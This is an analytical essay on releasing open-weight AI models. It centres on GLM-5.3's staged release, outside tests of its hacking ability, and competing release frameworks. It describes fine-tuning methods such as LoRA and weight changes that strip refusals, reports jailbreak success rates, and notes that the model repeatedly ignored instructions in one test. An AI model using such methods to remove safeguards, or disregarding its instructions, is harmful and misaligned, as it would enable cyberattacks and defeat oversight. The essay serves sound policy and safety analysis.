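The method behind a modified model can remain dangerous for longer than the model itself, although the model seems more dangerous because anyone who can run it can use it at once. Llama 2-Chat 70B was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it, but a version without refusals would now be of little use to an attacker because much stronger open models comply with harmful requests without modification. The method Lermen and colleagues used to remove Llama 2-Chat's refusals, LoRA training on harmful examples, still works on current models.

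LoRA and ROME have far more harmless uses than harmful ones, and restricting them would hurt clinics and museums along with attackers. But a model trained to comply with every request is useful mainly to security professionals and researchers studying safeguards, who are few enough for a developer to give them access individually.

General methods should usually be public, since secrecy would do a lot of harm and provide little protection. Modified models, and training data written to make a model harmful, are better shared on request. Software whose only purpose is to remove safeguards is a harder case because it falls between these categories. It is technically a method, but it works almost like a finished product for the user, and unlike a modified model, it can also be applied to future models.

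### Testing a model before its weights are public

Lermen and colleagues urged developers to test what fine-tuning could do to a model before deciding whether to release it. They pointed out that Meta had described Llama 2's safety training in detail without discussing the possibility that someone would remove it by fine-tuning. Such testing was still not normal practice by 2025. Wallace and colleagues wrote that developers of recent open models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests, although an attacker can change that version within hours.

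Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss to find out how capable it was compared with models already available, and how much more an attacker could get out of it after release. OpenAI considered the results along with the likely attackers and the available safeguards when deciding whether to release the model.

A result like this means little unless the tester states the attacker's resources, as OpenAI did. Lermen and colleagues suggested that developers might one day guarantee that a model withstands LoRA training up to a certain rank. Outsiders could check that guarantee more easily than a general claim of safety. It would not cover higher ranks or full fine-tuning, but even a low limit would be an advance, since rank-1 updates can already change whether a model refuses.

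OpenAI also gave marginal risk more weight than it had in earlier releases, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene once the weights were public. But marginal risk is a difficult measure because it depends on what other companies have just released. In Z.AI's own tests on ExploitBench, which measures how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, Moonshot's Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.3 54.4%. GLM-5.3 therefore improved on GLM-5.2 by 30.0 points but on Kimi K3 by only 22.2. Kimi K3 was due for open release a month before GLM-5.3, and using it as the baseline makes the same model's added risk look about a quarter smaller.

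### Gated downloads and staged release

A developer can restrict downloads of a model's weights by requiring people to identify themselves, accept terms or wait for approval. This keeps out some casual wrongdoers and creates a record of who received the first copies. But any approved copy can leak. If a developer approves 1,000 laboratories and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Restrictions work better for things that only a few people need, such as a set of sensitive test questions.

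Developers can keep more control by not releasing the weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own servers, or to chosen partners, and uses that time to look for problems before publishing the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI wrote their joint assessment while that release was still pending. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, three weeks after Z.AI had published the weights. An assessment that late can help defenders prepare, but it can't affect the decision to release.

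The assessment of GLM-5.2 also shows the limits of testing the released version. CAISI found the model somewhat harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that anyone running it on their own machines could still get around its safeguards.

### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings. Z.AI at first limited the model's most sensitive cybersecurity functions to those partners and to verified users, KrASIA reported. Other customers could already use the model through Z.AI's subscriptions and API.

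Z.AI deliberately trained a model to find security flaws by letting it practise in simulated environments. According to the company's documentation, quoted in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news report, the model's ability to exploit those flaws grew faster than expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack.

Z.AI produced GLM-5.3 entirely by further training GLM-5.2, without pretraining a new model or changing the architecture. This training more than doubled the model's ExploitBench score, whereas OpenAI's dedicated training of gpt-oss a year earlier had barely improved its hacking. The result is important evidence of how much dangerous skill fine-tuning can add, because it shows that OpenAI's small gain was not a general limit on further training. It doesn't show that someone training an adapter on a small budget could do the same, because Z.AI is a leading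 developer with a large collection of practice environments, some of them built by AI agents.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. KIberblick puts the minimum hardware requirement at 217 GB, which is only 2.3 bits per weight and implies heavy compression. Three 80 GB GPUs could hold that much and would cost $8.67 an hour at the H100 price given earlier. The model is therefore too large for a home computer, but someone with a modest budget could rent the hardware to run it.

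The delay also did not cover GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI had already published Flash's weights, while the main model's were still to come. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's later tests, Flash turned a known browser flaw into a working attack. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices.

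### What outside testers found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the model's release. According to Vonk, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far and placed it about four months behind the best US models.

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that Z.AI had released the model without meaningful safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

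Vonk gives more detail. Anthropic tried three techniques 50 times each. The weakest used only a misleading prompt. Changing the weights worked all 50 times, but 50 trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 6%. On a separate set of clearly harmful requests, it cut refusals from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, without reducing accuracy on science questions. Other people had posted modified versions online within days of the release.

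In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. CAISI's results on the same benchmark are less alarming, at 61.1% for GLM-5.3 and 100% for the best US model. However, CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks. GLM-5.3 can therefore be well behind the best models and still be close to one that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release.

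Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 also greatly weaken an argument made in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had not achieved the most serious kind of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence available then.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it keeps its own weights closed and GLM-5.3 is a cheaper competitor. Vonk also points out that Anthropic's report doesn't mention the two-week delay. Both companies can still be right about the safeguards. Z.AI may well have strengthened the refusals in those two weeks, and GLM-5.3 did refuse most openly harmful requests, but changing the weights removed the refusals.

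AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in a later test by Irregular, an AI security firm, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

### What the two weeks achieved

The two-week delay did little to strengthen the model's safeguards. No known training method would have made its refusals hard to remove, and there was not enough time to retrain it on filtered data. Z.AI seems to have understood this. According to Axios, it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

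The delay was more valuable for repairing other people's software. Partners could use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws before attackers had it, and Z.AI offered to scan the code of open-source projects. The company said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Anthropic gave its partners a longer head start with Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000. These counts don't show how many flaws were repaired, and an attacker with the same model could still exploit any that weren't. A delay based on how quickly maintainers could make repairs would have been more useful than a fixed two weeks.

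The delay also ended before CAISI or Anthropic had published any results. If Z.AI had waited for those results, it would have known how easily others could strip the safeguards, though it might still have released the weights.

There is little public evidence of harm so far. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, and that this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but 39 days is a short time. An attacker running the model privately also leaves no record with Z.AI, so investigators might not be able to tell which model the attacker used.

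Supporters of open models also argue that openness prevents a few companies from concentrating power, an argument that doesn't depend on the number of attacks. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (Newsroom America, 2026) cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who calls this the clearest reason for open models. A staged release is compatible with this aim because the public eventually gets the weights, but permanent registered access isn't, because the company decides who qualifies.

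### Competing rules for release

The frameworks proposed in 2026 agree that developers should assess a model before releasing its weights, but they have different starting points. Tse and colleagues start with capability, and propose that extra caution begin at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones. Zhang's taxonomy starts with the people who might attack. *Beyond the Binary* proposes that the degree of openness depend on how safe the developer has shown the model to be, instead of a simple choice between open and closed.

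Z.AI helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, so GLM-5.3 is a fair test of how such a rule works in practice. The company was more cautious for two weeks when the model's hacking ability rose, but then released the weights, which can't be undone. A lower threshold achieves little unless the framework also sets conditions for releasing the weights.

The answer would be more mixed from Zhang's starting point. Cost and hardware still keep many amateurs from using a model as large as GLM-5.3, but a criminal group could afford the hardware and the work of removing the model's refusals. A developer might therefore release the model if it were worried mainly about amateurs, but not if it were worried about organised crime.

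The approaches differ most over which existing models count when a developer judges marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that had no refusals, which they used to estimate what attackers could already get from o3 by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. If attackers can do that easily, an open model slightly weaker than the best closed one adds little risk. But Anthropic's attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on, and outsiders can't download Mythos Preview. For an attacker who can't get help from the closed models, GLM-5.3 may be a large improvement over anything else available, even though it is four months behind. A developer should therefore remove its model's refusals and compare it with closed models in the form the public can use.
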